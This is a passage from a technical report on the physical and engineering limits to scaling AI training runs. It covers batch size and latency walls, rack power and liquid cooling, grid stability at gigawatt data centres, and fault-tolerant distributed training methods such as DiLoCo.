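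Other work suggests that the critical batch size keeps growing in longer runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier rule that puts it at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. If developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, the critical batch size under this rule grows as compute to the power 0.235, faster than the sixth root but slower than DeepSeek's rule.

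Batches larger than this rule allows have worked well in several cases. For the 600 billion tokens used to train the models that Merrill and colleagues studied, the rule gives a batch of 8 million tokens, half of what they measured. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, it gives 1.2 million, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that raising the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the loss by no more than 0.004. The largest example is *InfiX-V1* (2026), a sparse model trained on 13.36 trillion tokens. Its developers gradually raised the batch to about 100 million tokens, three times the rule's 34 million, although a smaller batch might have worked better.

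The need to divide work among GPUs has already led one team to accept less learning from the same data. In tests for the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters learned more from the same 400 billion tokens when the team cut the batch from 1,024 sequences to 512, and more again at 256. The team chose 512 because 256 was too small to divide efficiently among its GPUs.

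In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) question the 2018 theory. Many developers now keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, constant for most of a run. Under this schedule, larger batches needed more data to reach a high loss but less to reach a low one, which the theory rules out. The best batch size rose as training progressed. Part of the effect may come from using the same learning rate for every batch size, since small batches usually need a lower one. Still, a sparse model whose batch grew from 2 million to 6 million tokens did better than one with a fixed batch of 4 million.

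### Newer optimisers

The optimiser is the method that turns gradients into parameter adjustments. AdamW, the usual one, scales each parameter's adjustment separately. The newer Muon treats a whole matrix at once and evens out the adjustment in different directions. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimiser reaches a given loss with about half the compute of AdamW, and that its saving in tokens grows with batch size. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon's critical batch size was at least as large as AdamW's, though in tests on a model with only 320 million parameters.

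It is hard to say how much Muon raises the critical batch size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) explains that a plot of updates against batch size may have no clear bend, or several, so the answer depends on how the critical batch size is defined. Developers have still moved to much larger batches with Muon. *InfiX-V1* used Muon for most of its parameters, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) uses a standard batch of 25 million tokens in its comparisons.

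### Deeper models and more data

A batch of 100 million tokens would probably raise the wall by less than a factor of 25², because larger models also tend to have more blocks. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the ratio of batch size to blocks, which is 4 million tokens to 100 blocks in the formula, to stay roughly constant as both numbers grew. From the Chinchilla models they derived a rule for depth, L ≈ 3.67 × (N/10⁶)^0.27, which would give a model with 440 trillion parameters nearly 800 blocks. Under this rule, for a three-month run and a latency of 9 microseconds, the wall varies widely with batch size.

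| Batch size | Blocks at the wall | Latency wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 tokens per block (original assumption) | – | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Stays at 17 million tokens | 690 | 8 × 10³⁰ |
| Stays at 100 million tokens | 1,000 | 1 × 10³² |
| Grows as 22.91 × D^0.47, to 4.4 billion tokens | 2,300 | 6 × 10³⁴ |

The last row extends the batch-size rule far beyond any run tried so far, so it is more a possibility than a forecast. The middle rows are probably too low because they assume that batches stop growing. Developers could also build wider models with fewer blocks. Halving the depth would quadruple the wall, but there is little research on how much worse such models would be.

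Developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run after training. At r tokens per parameter, the factor 3/320 becomes 3/(16r), so a tenfold higher ratio lowers the wall to a tenth if the batch size stays the same. But more data also permits larger batches. By the D^0.47 rule, ten times as much data raises the square of the batch size by a factor of 8.7, which nearly offsets the reduction.

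Sparse models have a similar trade-off. With E experts per block, each expert gets 1/E of the tokens, and the formula's limit falls by a factor of E. If the critical batch size grows with the square root of E, as the simulations assume, the two effects cancel. If it grows faster, sparse runs could become larger than dense ones.

Data may also run out first. A run at the original wall would need about 9 quadrillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens would be available for training by 2030, not counting text that AI models generate for the purpose.

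### Larger NVLink groups

The first limit, at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is out of date for the newest hardware. It assumes NVLink groups of eight GPUs, but Blackwell and Rubin racks have 72. If a group works as one large chip, the bandwidth limit rises with the square of the group's size, so going from 8 to 72 GPUs multiplies it by 81. That would bring it to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10³⁰ at which latency starts to reduce utilisation. The true figure is probably lower, since the full simulation gave only 4 × 10²⁹ even with NVLink between all GPUs.

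### Reinforcement learning

The wall applies most directly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task. A program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more likely. The attempts don't depend on one another, so different sites can generate them at the same time. The sites only have to receive new parameters and send back finished attempts.

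Within one attempt, the model still has to generate tokens one at a time. With 100 blocks and 9 microseconds per multiplication, a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, so an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes at least three minutes. If each round of such attempts could start only after the previous update, a three-month run could make only about 44,000 updates. But one round can include millions of attempts, and developers can start the next round before the current update is ready. Compute can therefore keep growing as long as additional attempts improve the updates, which is the same question as the critical batch size.

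### The largest runs so far

The largest known training run produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is 1/40 of the first limit for H100 clusters and 1/40,000 of the original wall. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but leading companies now reveal little about their training. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one run at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, it could do about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months.

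A single site could come close to the first limit within about a year. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to have enough compute for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so three months at that rate would total 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a likely range of 4 to 6. The trend has exceptions, such as GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to increase training compute again after learning to scale up the later stages of training.

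Growth at this rate can't last, because the capacity of the largest site grows only 3.3-fold a year and chip sales 2.5-fold. Runs have grown faster than that partly because they have been getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training and thinks this trend could end around 2027. The next table starts from Grok 4 and shows when runs would reach each limit at two rates of growth.

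| Limit | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | At 5 times a year | At 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation falls on H100 clusters | 2 × 10²⁸ | 40 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Utilisation falls with NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 800 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Original latency wall | 2 × 10³¹ | 40,000 | 2032 | 2037 |
| Latency wall if batches keep growing | 6 × 10³⁴ | 110 million | 2037 | 2045 |

The wall is therefore unlikely to stop growth before 2030. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in 2024. It estimated that the wall lies between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, and judged that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip production. The wall could limit growth in the 2030s unless batches keep growing or models become shallower.

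A limit on how far a training run can be divided among chips would restrict only the size of a single run. A company with more chips than one run can use could train several models at once, generate data for them or serve more users, because none of this work has to wait for one long sequence of updates. It could also run many more experiments with larger batches and wider models, the changes most likely to raise the limit.

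## Power and cooling at a single site

Every chip in a training run needs electricity, and almost all of that electricity turns into heat. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 1.04 GW of IT power, 30% more than the average electricity use of San Diego. Cooling requires additional power. Epoch AI assumes that a site's total peak demand is about 1.2 times its IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others.

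### From the power line to the chip

A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the heat lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current. Grids therefore carry electricity at hundreds of thousands of volts, while a chip needs less than one. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes the usual steps in between. Transformers lower the incoming supply from, say, 35,000 volts to 415 volts of alternating current (AC). The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over if the grid fails, to the racks that hold the servers. Power supplies in each rack convert it to 54 volts of direct current (DC), and converters next to the chips lower the voltage again. These steps may lose more than 10% of the energy.

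| Step | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Heating of lines and transformers, stability of the grid |
| Distribution in the building | Copper and conversion losses |
| Rack | Very high current, space for power supplies |
| Last few centimetres to the chip | Thousands of amperes at under a volt |
| Liquid loop | Flow rate and coolant temperature |
| Outdoor coolers | Air temperature and airflow, or water supply |

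### Why rack voltage has to rise

Nvidia packs its GPUs tightly so that copper can link them, and this density has raised the power draw of a rack much faster than that of a single GPU.

| Rack | GPUs | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | – | about 10 |
| H100 generation | – | about 35 |
| Blackwell | 72 | about 120 |
| Vera Rubin | 72 | at least 166 |
| Kyber with Rubin Ultra (announced for 2027) | 144 | up to 600 |

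The Rubin figure counts only the GPUs, at 2,300 watts each. The Kyber figure, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*, is probably too high now, because Nvidia announced it for the four-die package that it has reportedly cancelled. If the rack had 144 GPUs that each used as much power as Rubin, its GPUs would need about 330 kW. Nvidia is still preparing for 1 MW racks.

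A 1 MW rack would draw about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts, but only 1,250 at 800 volts. According to NVIDIA, a 54-volt rack would need up to 200 kg of copper bars. Bars of that weight, running the height of the rack and back, have a resistance of roughly 10 millionths of an ohm, so they would lose about 3.4 kW as heat. At 800 volts, a fifteenth of the copper could carry the current and would lose only about 230 watts.

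Space is a bigger obstacle to building such a rack than copper or lost heat, neither of which would prevent it. The power supplies for 1 MW at 54 volts would fill a whole rack and leave no room for computers. Operators could put them in a second rack beside each rack of computers, but that would move the GPUs further apart, and the dense rack was meant to keep them close together. NVIDIA calculates that a 1 GW site would need 200 tonnes of copper for the bars. That copper would cost a few million dollars, at a site costing tens of billions.

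Higher voltage moves the problem of high current closer to the chip. In NVIDIA's design, a converter next to the GPU lowers 800 volts to about 12 in one step. A 2,300-watt GPU then draws about 190 amperes from the converter, and about 3,000 after a final step lowers the voltage to less than one volt. Direct current is also harder to interrupt in an emergency because it doesn't regularly fall to zero. Alternating current does so 100 or 120 times a second, which helps a circuit breaker put out the arc that forms when it opens. In *From Grid to Chip*, Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) therefore expect DC sites to need more careful grounding and protection. Electric cars and solar farms already use similar voltages, so many of the parts exist.

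Operators can switch to 800-volt power in stages. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes a power rack, due in the second half of 2026, that supplies 800 volts to nearby racks in a building wired for AC. Units that power a whole row, up to 2 MW, should follow in 2027. Equipment that converts the grid supply to 800 volts in one step is meant for later buildings.

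### Why these racks need liquid

The mass of coolant that must flow through a rack each second is

flow = power / (specific heat × temperature rise)

Water absorbs about 4,190 joules per kilogram for each degree it warms. If it warms by 10 °C, removing 120 kW of heat from a rack takes 120,000 / (4,190 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kg of water per second, or about three litres. Air absorbs only about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree, and a kilogram of it fills more than 0.8 m³. Removing the same heat with the same temperature rise would take 10 m³ of air per second, blowing through the front of the rack at about 8 metres per second. Removing 600 kW would take 14 litres of water per second, or air moving at 38 metres per second, which is hurricane force.

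Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how data centers remove heat from their chips. Liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and transfers their heat to a separate water loop, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Chillers, which work like refrigerators, then move the heat from the water to the outside. Some chillers pass the heat to a cooling tower, where part of a second stream of water evaporates. Others blow outdoor air over their coils, which doesn't evaporate any water.

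Evaporative cooling is efficient but needs a lot of water. Each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 million joules, so a site that removed 1 GW of heat this way would use 36 million litres a day. Over a year, that is about a fifth of the 17.4 billion gallons that all US data centres used directly in 2023.

Air cooling saves water but uses more electricity, especially in hot places. Stargate's planned site in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 GW of IT power, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates it will need about 2 GW in total. Warmer coolant reduces the electricity needed for cooling. Nvidia's Rubin racks accept liquid at 45 °C, which is hotter than the outdoor air in most places on most days, so a radiator with pumps and fans can often cool them without a chiller.

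### Why training makes power demand swing

The chips in a training run calculate together and then pause together to exchange gradients. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by 80% almost at once during these pauses. If 100,000 of them ran in step, demand would drop by 56 MW within milliseconds and return moments later. Demand at an ordinary data centre is steadier because it runs thousands of unrelated jobs whose fluctuations mostly cancel out.

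Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, measured power swings in a large training job on H100 servers at Microsoft. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or one swing every five seconds to three swings a second. They point out that less synchronised training would reduce the swings but can make models learn less well.

Grids store very little energy, so generation has to match demand continuously. When demand jumps, generators slow down slightly until power plants raise their output, which can take minutes. Some grid operators therefore limit how fast a large customer's demand may change. Alberta's operator allows 10 MW per minute and Denmark's allows 60, according to Song and colleagues. At those rates, a 1 GW site would need at least 70 minutes in Alberta and about 12 in Denmark to go from 30% to 100% of full power.

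Regular power swings are more dangerous than single ones because they can build up when they match a grid's natural frequencies. Below 1 Hz, distant parts of a grid can swing against each other, and from about 7 Hz upwards, turbine shafts can twist. In January 2019, power swings of only about 200 MW at a faulty plant in Florida caused growing oscillations in the grid. They did no serious damage, but Choukse and colleagues warn that the power draw of a large training job could swing by much more.

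Utilities have already recorded oscillations from data centres. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, that contained a regular oscillation at 0.40 Hz. The computers' changing workload caused it, though engineers first took it for grid instability. Dominion also recorded a two-hour oscillation at about 14.7 Hz, which came from the input circuits of a data centre's UPS units, so smoothing the GPUs' workload would not necessarily have prevented it.

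Southern Company, another US utility, now limits the power swings a customer may cause to 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz and 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz. If a 1 GW site alternated evenly between 30% and 100% of its power, the swing at its main frequency would have an amplitude of about 450 MW, roughly 45 times the 10 MW limit. The site would have to remove almost all of this variation to connect there.

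### Smoothing the swings

The simplest remedy is to give idle GPUs extra work. Choukse and colleagues wrote software that starts unneeded matrix multiplications when activity drops and stops them when the real work resumes. It slowed training by less than 5%. Oracle says in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* that it has used a similar method on customers' training jobs.

Newer Nvidia GPUs can limit power swings in hardware by keeping their power above a set floor. In a simulation based on the measured H100 job, a floor at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Short peaks can still reach 110%, so the power of a 100 MW job could vary by 20 MW, which is too much for a utility that allows only 10 MW. The hardware also wears out. Choukse and colleagues expected it to last reasonably well compared with a GPU's typical five years, but Oracle puts its life at one to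 two years, depending on use.

Energy storage smooths power demand without wasting the energy. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes capacitors in the rack's power supplies that hold 65 joules per GPU. The capacitors charge when the GPUs are idle and discharge when the GPUs are busy. In a test during language model training, they cut peak demand on the grid by 30% and removed most of the rapid variation.

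The energy storage a site needs depends on how long its power swings last. Suppose a GPU alternates evenly between two levels 1,000 watts apart. To keep demand at the average, the storage must supply 500 watts for half of each cycle. That takes about 83 joules at 3 Hz, close to what Nvidia installed, but 1,250 joules at 0.2 Hz.

Batteries can cover the longer swings. If a whole site's demand swung by 700 MW at 0.2 Hz, they would need to store only about 240 kilowatt-hours but deliver 350 MW. Stopping a large job takes far more storage. If demand fell by 700 MW and the grid allowed a change of 10 MW per minute, the batteries would have to absorb about 410 megawatt-hours. Grid batteries of that size already exist, and winding the GPUs down slowly could reduce the amount. Together, GPU controls, storage in the racks and large batteries can therefore meet strict limits, but they require extra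 equipment and waste some energy.

### When data centres disconnect all at once

On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia quickly disconnected about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid. A 230,000-volt line had failed, and its protection had correctly switched it off, but the fault briefly lowered the voltage nearby. To protect the computers, uninterruptible power supplies switched them to batteries and then to backup generators. The American Public Power Association reports that 2,970 MW disconnected first. With less demand, the voltage rose too high, which made more data centres disconnect.

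The Dominion load transfer in July 2026 was the largest such event that PJM, the grid operator, had seen, but PJM reported no significant effects on reliability. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) names the data centres' response to a change in voltage as the likely cause. Many sites were involved, but a single site of several gigawatts could cause the same loss of load on its own.

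Staying connected through a fault is technically possible. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a site of about 200 MW in New Mexico that kept running when the voltage fell by half. The current at the point of measurement doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes until the voltage recovered. Since August 2026, Texas has required large customers to stay connected through specified voltage dips and return to at least 90% of their earlier power within two seconds. Denmark and Australia have similar rules.

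It is less certain that new sites will behave as their owners promise. Owners usually use simulations of a site to show that it complies, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam found no case where a finished model of a particular data centre had been successfully tested against a disturbance that its makers had not used to tune it. Common models also leave out the counters that disconnect some sites after a third voltage dip.

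### How the first gigawatt sites get power and lose heat

Some owners rely on the grid and others build their own power plants. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that two of the three Colossus data centres run entirely on a 1.2 GW gas plant that xAI built in Mississippi. Amazon's New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater sites depend on the grid. Stargate Abilene uses both on-site gas and grid power, some of it from local wind farms.

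Among OpenAI's other Stargate sites, those in Shackelford County and New Mexico will use on-site gas, while those in Michigan and Wisconsin will use the grid. At least six of the seven Stargate sites will be cooled by closed liquid loops that don't evaporate water. Epoch AI expects the gas plants and closed loops to save time but raise costs.

A site with its own gas plant does not have to wait for a grid connection, but power swings are harder to handle. On a large grid, hundreds of generators share each swing, while at an isolated site a few turbines have to adjust their output to match it. An industry commentary in Power Magazine says that these swings often fatigue the turbines and lead to repairs or shutdowns, and it recommends batteries.

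Diesel generators usually provide only backup power. One of the data centres Amazon is building for Anthropic has plans for 238 of them. In the US, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a much stricter permit. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could emit that much in a few hours, although the engines could run for much longer.

### A training run of 4 to 16 gigawatts

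Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, project that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. They expect training compute to grow by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and divided this by gains in energy efficiency and increases in the length of runs. The result is that power grows by a factor of up to 2.9 a year. The lower end of their range continues the past trend, a factor of 2.2 a year. They did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the electricity.

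Current building plans fit the low end better. The largest site in Epoch AI's November ranking of planned capacity is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which is expected to have 2.3 GW of IT power in mid-2028. From there, the record would have to grow by about a quarter each year to reach 4 GW by the end of 2030, or by a factor of about 2.2 each year to reach 16 GW. The recent trend in site records implies 35 GW by late 2030, which looks much less likely than either.

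Outdoor air could cool a 16 GW site. If the air warmed by 10 °C as it passed through the coolers at two metres per second, the openings would need a total area of about 0.7 km², a fifth of the area of Abilene's campus. The coolers would take up more land than that because they would have to be spaced so that they didn't draw in one another's hot exhaust. Evaporating water instead would use about 570 million litres a day, three times the average daily use of all US data centres in 2023. Few places could supply that much water, but a site cooled by air wouldn't need it.

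Enough fuel for 16 GW could also be supplied. Gas plants that turn half of the fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 73 million m³ a day, which is more than one large pipeline usually carries but 2 to 3% of US gas production. Supplying the site from the grid would take roughly six to eight lines at the highest voltage used in the US, and enough power plants to feed them.

Grid operators and local authorities can stop a site long before it reaches these limits. Song and colleagues report that grid operators in Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands have paused new applications to connect. They also cite an analysis that found the US grid could take another 76 GW of demand if new customers accepted brief cuts in supply at busy times. Under present rules, operators count every site at its highest demand, so they can refuse such customers. In Michigan, a local authority suspended the water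 supply to one data centre for 12 months.

Grid stability is the hardest technical problem at this scale. PJM's grid got through the sudden loss of 3.8 GW, but a 16 GW site that disconnected all at once would remove about four times as much. Engineers could divide the site into blocks with separate connections and protection, so that one fault wouldn't disconnect them all, and use batteries to limit how quickly demand changes. They could also build the site off the grid, but then its own power plants and batteries would have to handle every swing in demand. Each of these methods works at smaller sizes, but nobody has yet tested them together on a site of several gigawatts.

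## Training when chips fail or sit far apart

A company that couldn't get 16 GW at one site could spread a training run over several smaller ones. The run would still need millions of chips, and some of them would always be broken. In ordinary training, all the chips must finish one update before any of them starts the next, so one dead chip stops the whole run and a slow link between sites delays it.

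### How often a large cluster fails

If chips fail independently, a cluster of N chips has N times as many failures per hour as a single chip:

time between failures of the cluster = time between failures of one chip / N

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times over a 54-day period, or about once every three hours. Hardware caused about 78% of these interruptions. Each GPU was still fairly reliable, since the total works out to one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years. At the same rate per GPU, a run on a million GPUs would be interrupted about every three minutes.

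Failure rates differ a lot between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta data showing that jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before failing. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. For 100,000 GPUs, it gives a figure of one failure every 18 minutes. The table converts these figures, assuming eight GPUs per server.

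| Meta figures | One failure per GPU every | One failure per million GPUs every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 GPUs | 11 months | 29 seconds |
| 16,384 GPUs (Llama 3) | 5.8 years | 3 minutes |
| About 32,000 GPUs | 9.5 years | 5 minutes |
| 100,000 GPUs | 3.4 years | 1.8 minutes |

Engineers can make clusters more reliable. Faulty GPUs caused 30% of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, but only 7.4% in the 32,000-GPU job, after Meta had fixed specific faults and removed unreliable GPUs. Memory then became the most common cause, at 23%. Such gains are small, however, compared with the growth in the number of chips.

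### Saving copies of the model

Developers protect a run by regularly saving a copy of the model's parameters and the optimiser's data, which they call a checkpoint. After a failure, all the chips load the latest copy and redo the work since then. Saving often takes up time, while saving rarely means redoing more work. In 1974 John Young worked out the best compromise:

best interval = √(2 × save time × time between failures)

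With a million GPUs, a failure every 182 seconds and a save time of 10 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 10 × 182) ≈ 60 seconds. Saving then takes 10 of every 60 seconds, or 17% of the time. Each failure also loses 30 seconds of work on average, which wastes another 17%. The next table uses Llama 3's failure rate and the same save time.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
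|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 8 minutes | 4% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 10% |
| 1 million | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 33% |

The loss grows with the square root of both the number of chips and the save time, so faster saving reduces it. A GPU can copy its data to the memory of its host computer instead of writing to distant storage. Salpekar and colleagues found that moving a gigabyte from host memory to the GPU takes about 60 milliseconds. If a model has 3 trillion parameters spread over 8,192 GPUs, and each parameter needs 14 bytes including the optimiser's data, every GPU holds about 5 GB. Copying that should take about 0.3 seconds, which would reduce the loss for a million GPUs from 33% to about 6%.

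A server that breaks loses the copy of the model in its memory, so another machine has to hold one too. Data parallelism already provides this second copy, because each group of chips holds the complete model.

### Why restarting is the bigger problem

Young's formula leaves out restart time. On Meta's cluster of 98,000 GPUs, finding replacement hardware could take five minutes if the software returned every GPU to the company's pool and requested a new set. Keeping spare servers ready avoids most of that delay. Reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs, and the first update after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

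Even after much optimisation, a restart took up to ten minutes. With a ten-minute restart and a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time (8 minutes in every 18). A cluster of a million GPUs would usually fail again before the restart finished, so the run would hardly progress, however fast it could save checkpoints.

Restarting everything still works well for smaller runs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model whose developers kept four spare servers for the 60 in use. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how TikTok's Chinese owner combines spare machines with automatic fault-finding and faster ways to save progress and update software. This system kept a run on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work 97% of the time over three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs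 reached 95 to 97%.

Reinforcement learning needs a different approach to failures, because some machines generate attempts at tasks while others update the model. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes software that restarts only the part that failed, without losing the attempts in progress. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and frequent failures, the system spent 80% of the time on useful work.

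### Continuing without the failed group

For larger runs, Meta's engineers changed the training method so that most of the cluster keeps training after a failure. They divided 98,000 H100s, spread across four buildings, into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the other 11 average their gradients without it.

The model changes while the failed group is offline, so once the group has replacement hardware, it copies the current parameters from the healthy groups while they work on the next update. It contributes a gradient of zero to that update and receives the combined gradient from the others. Applying this gradient to the copied parameters gives it the same model as the healthy groups.

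Salpekar and colleagues estimate that each failure now stalls the whole cluster for three minutes instead of ten. For the other seven minutes of the repair, 11 of the 12 groups keep working, so the share of useful time is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

This figure depends on two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. In the test, the cluster stalled for about three minutes when a group failed and another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. With stalls that long, the figure would be about 72%. Software that smooths the cluster's power demand caused 45 seconds of the delay.

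Dropping a group means some updates use less data. In tests on 256 GPUs, this made no clear difference to the final models, even when three groups were missing for thousands of updates.

In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose having several groups of chips process each portion of the data, so that it isn't lost when one group fails. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, their method shortened training by 40 to 50% compared with ordinary duplication. But it takes two to three times as much computation as training without duplicates, so Meta's approach seems more efficient if models can tolerate the missing data.

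In a cluster of a million GPUs, one would fail every three minutes, so a ten-minute restart or even a three-minute stall after each failure would take too long. At that scale, most of the chips must be able to keep training without stopping when others fail.

### Slow chips and silent errors

A chip can also hold up a run without failing. During the training of Llama 3, a single slow GPU could delay thousands of others, and the delay often looked like a network problem. Meta has since built a tool that traces which GPUs the others are waiting for. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the server responsible 97.8% of the time.

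Silent data corruption is harder to find because the faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Averaging the gradients spreads the mistake to every copy of the model, and later checkpoints contain it too. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers traced the fault to one server.

ByteDance's software checks for sudden fivefold rises in the loss or the gradients. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that the corruption has already affected training by the time these rises appear. Meta also runs the same training steps several times on individual servers and compares the results. Meta has to turn off some faster calculation methods to make the results exactly repeatable, so this check suits separate tests better than the main training run.

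Numerical errors caused 37 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, or 5.5% of the total, and some took days to investigate. At the same rate, a million GPUs would have one about every 90 minutes, too often to investigate each by hand. However, all 37 came from seven of about 4,000 servers. A million GPUs might have around 220 such servers, and finding and removing them would prevent most of the errors. Errors too small to cause a visible jump might go unnoticed, and it is hard to know how much damage they do.

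### Many local updates, then one shared update

Distance would matter less if sites didn't have to exchange gradients at every update. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method for this called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site makes many updates on its own, typically between 30 and 500, with an ordinary optimiser.
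3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimiser treats the average as a gradient, uses it to update the shared model, and sends the result to every site.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average decrease is 0.08, so averaging the two models would set the parameter to 0.92. The second optimiser also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which makes the final model much better.

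The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so its gradients take up 810 GB at 16 bits each. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an update to a model of this size takes 26 seconds. If two sites train it with ordinary data parallelism, each must send 810 GB in that time, which requires 810 × 8 / 26 ≈ 250 Gb/s. If they exchange results only once every 100 updates, the average falls to 2.5 Gb/s. Shortening the numbers to 4 bits as well would reduce it to about 0.6 Gb/s.

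A link needs more capacity than this average if the sites send all their data at once and wait for it to arrive. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required 324 Gb/s with data parallelism and 34 Gb/s with DiLoCo. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, spreads the traffic more evenly by sending one part of the model at a time while training continues.

### Training that doesn't wait for every site

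The first versions of DiLoCo waited for every site at the end of a round. Google's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), no longer has to wait for all of them, which also makes it useful when chips fail. It divides a cluster into groups of chips called learners, which keep training while they send parts of their models to a central program. The program waits briefly and then merges whatever has arrived, so a failure interrupts only one learner.

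The next table gives the share of useful work in Google's simulations, which assume that each chip fails once a year.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group that stops after each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One group that continues with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

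Google's team found that M learners do about as well as a single group with 1/M as many chips. This rule gives a rough estimate for the largest site in 2030, which would have 20 million GPUs if today's growth continued. If each GPU failed once every 5.8 years, as Llama 3's did, the site would have as many failures as 3.4 million of the simulated chips. Split among 16 learners, each learner would perform like a group of about 215,000 simulated chips, and the cluster would do useful work roughly 85% of the time.

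That estimate is optimistic about how quickly a group can reorganise itself. The simulations assume this happens within tens of seconds, while Meta's restarts took minutes. Google's experiments also used only about a thousand real chips.

The short wait before merging was important. When Google trained a model on two generations of TPUs that ran at different speeds, waiting for every learner left the chips idle 16% of the time. Merging as soon as one learner reported kept them all busy, but the average score on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4. With a short wait for others to report, the chips stayed busy and the score was 55.3.

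### How much quality is lost

Model copies trained separately at different sites diverge, so DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. Charles and colleagues measured the effect on the loss. The table shows the change in loss compared with data parallelism, and a positive number means a worse model.

| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
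| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
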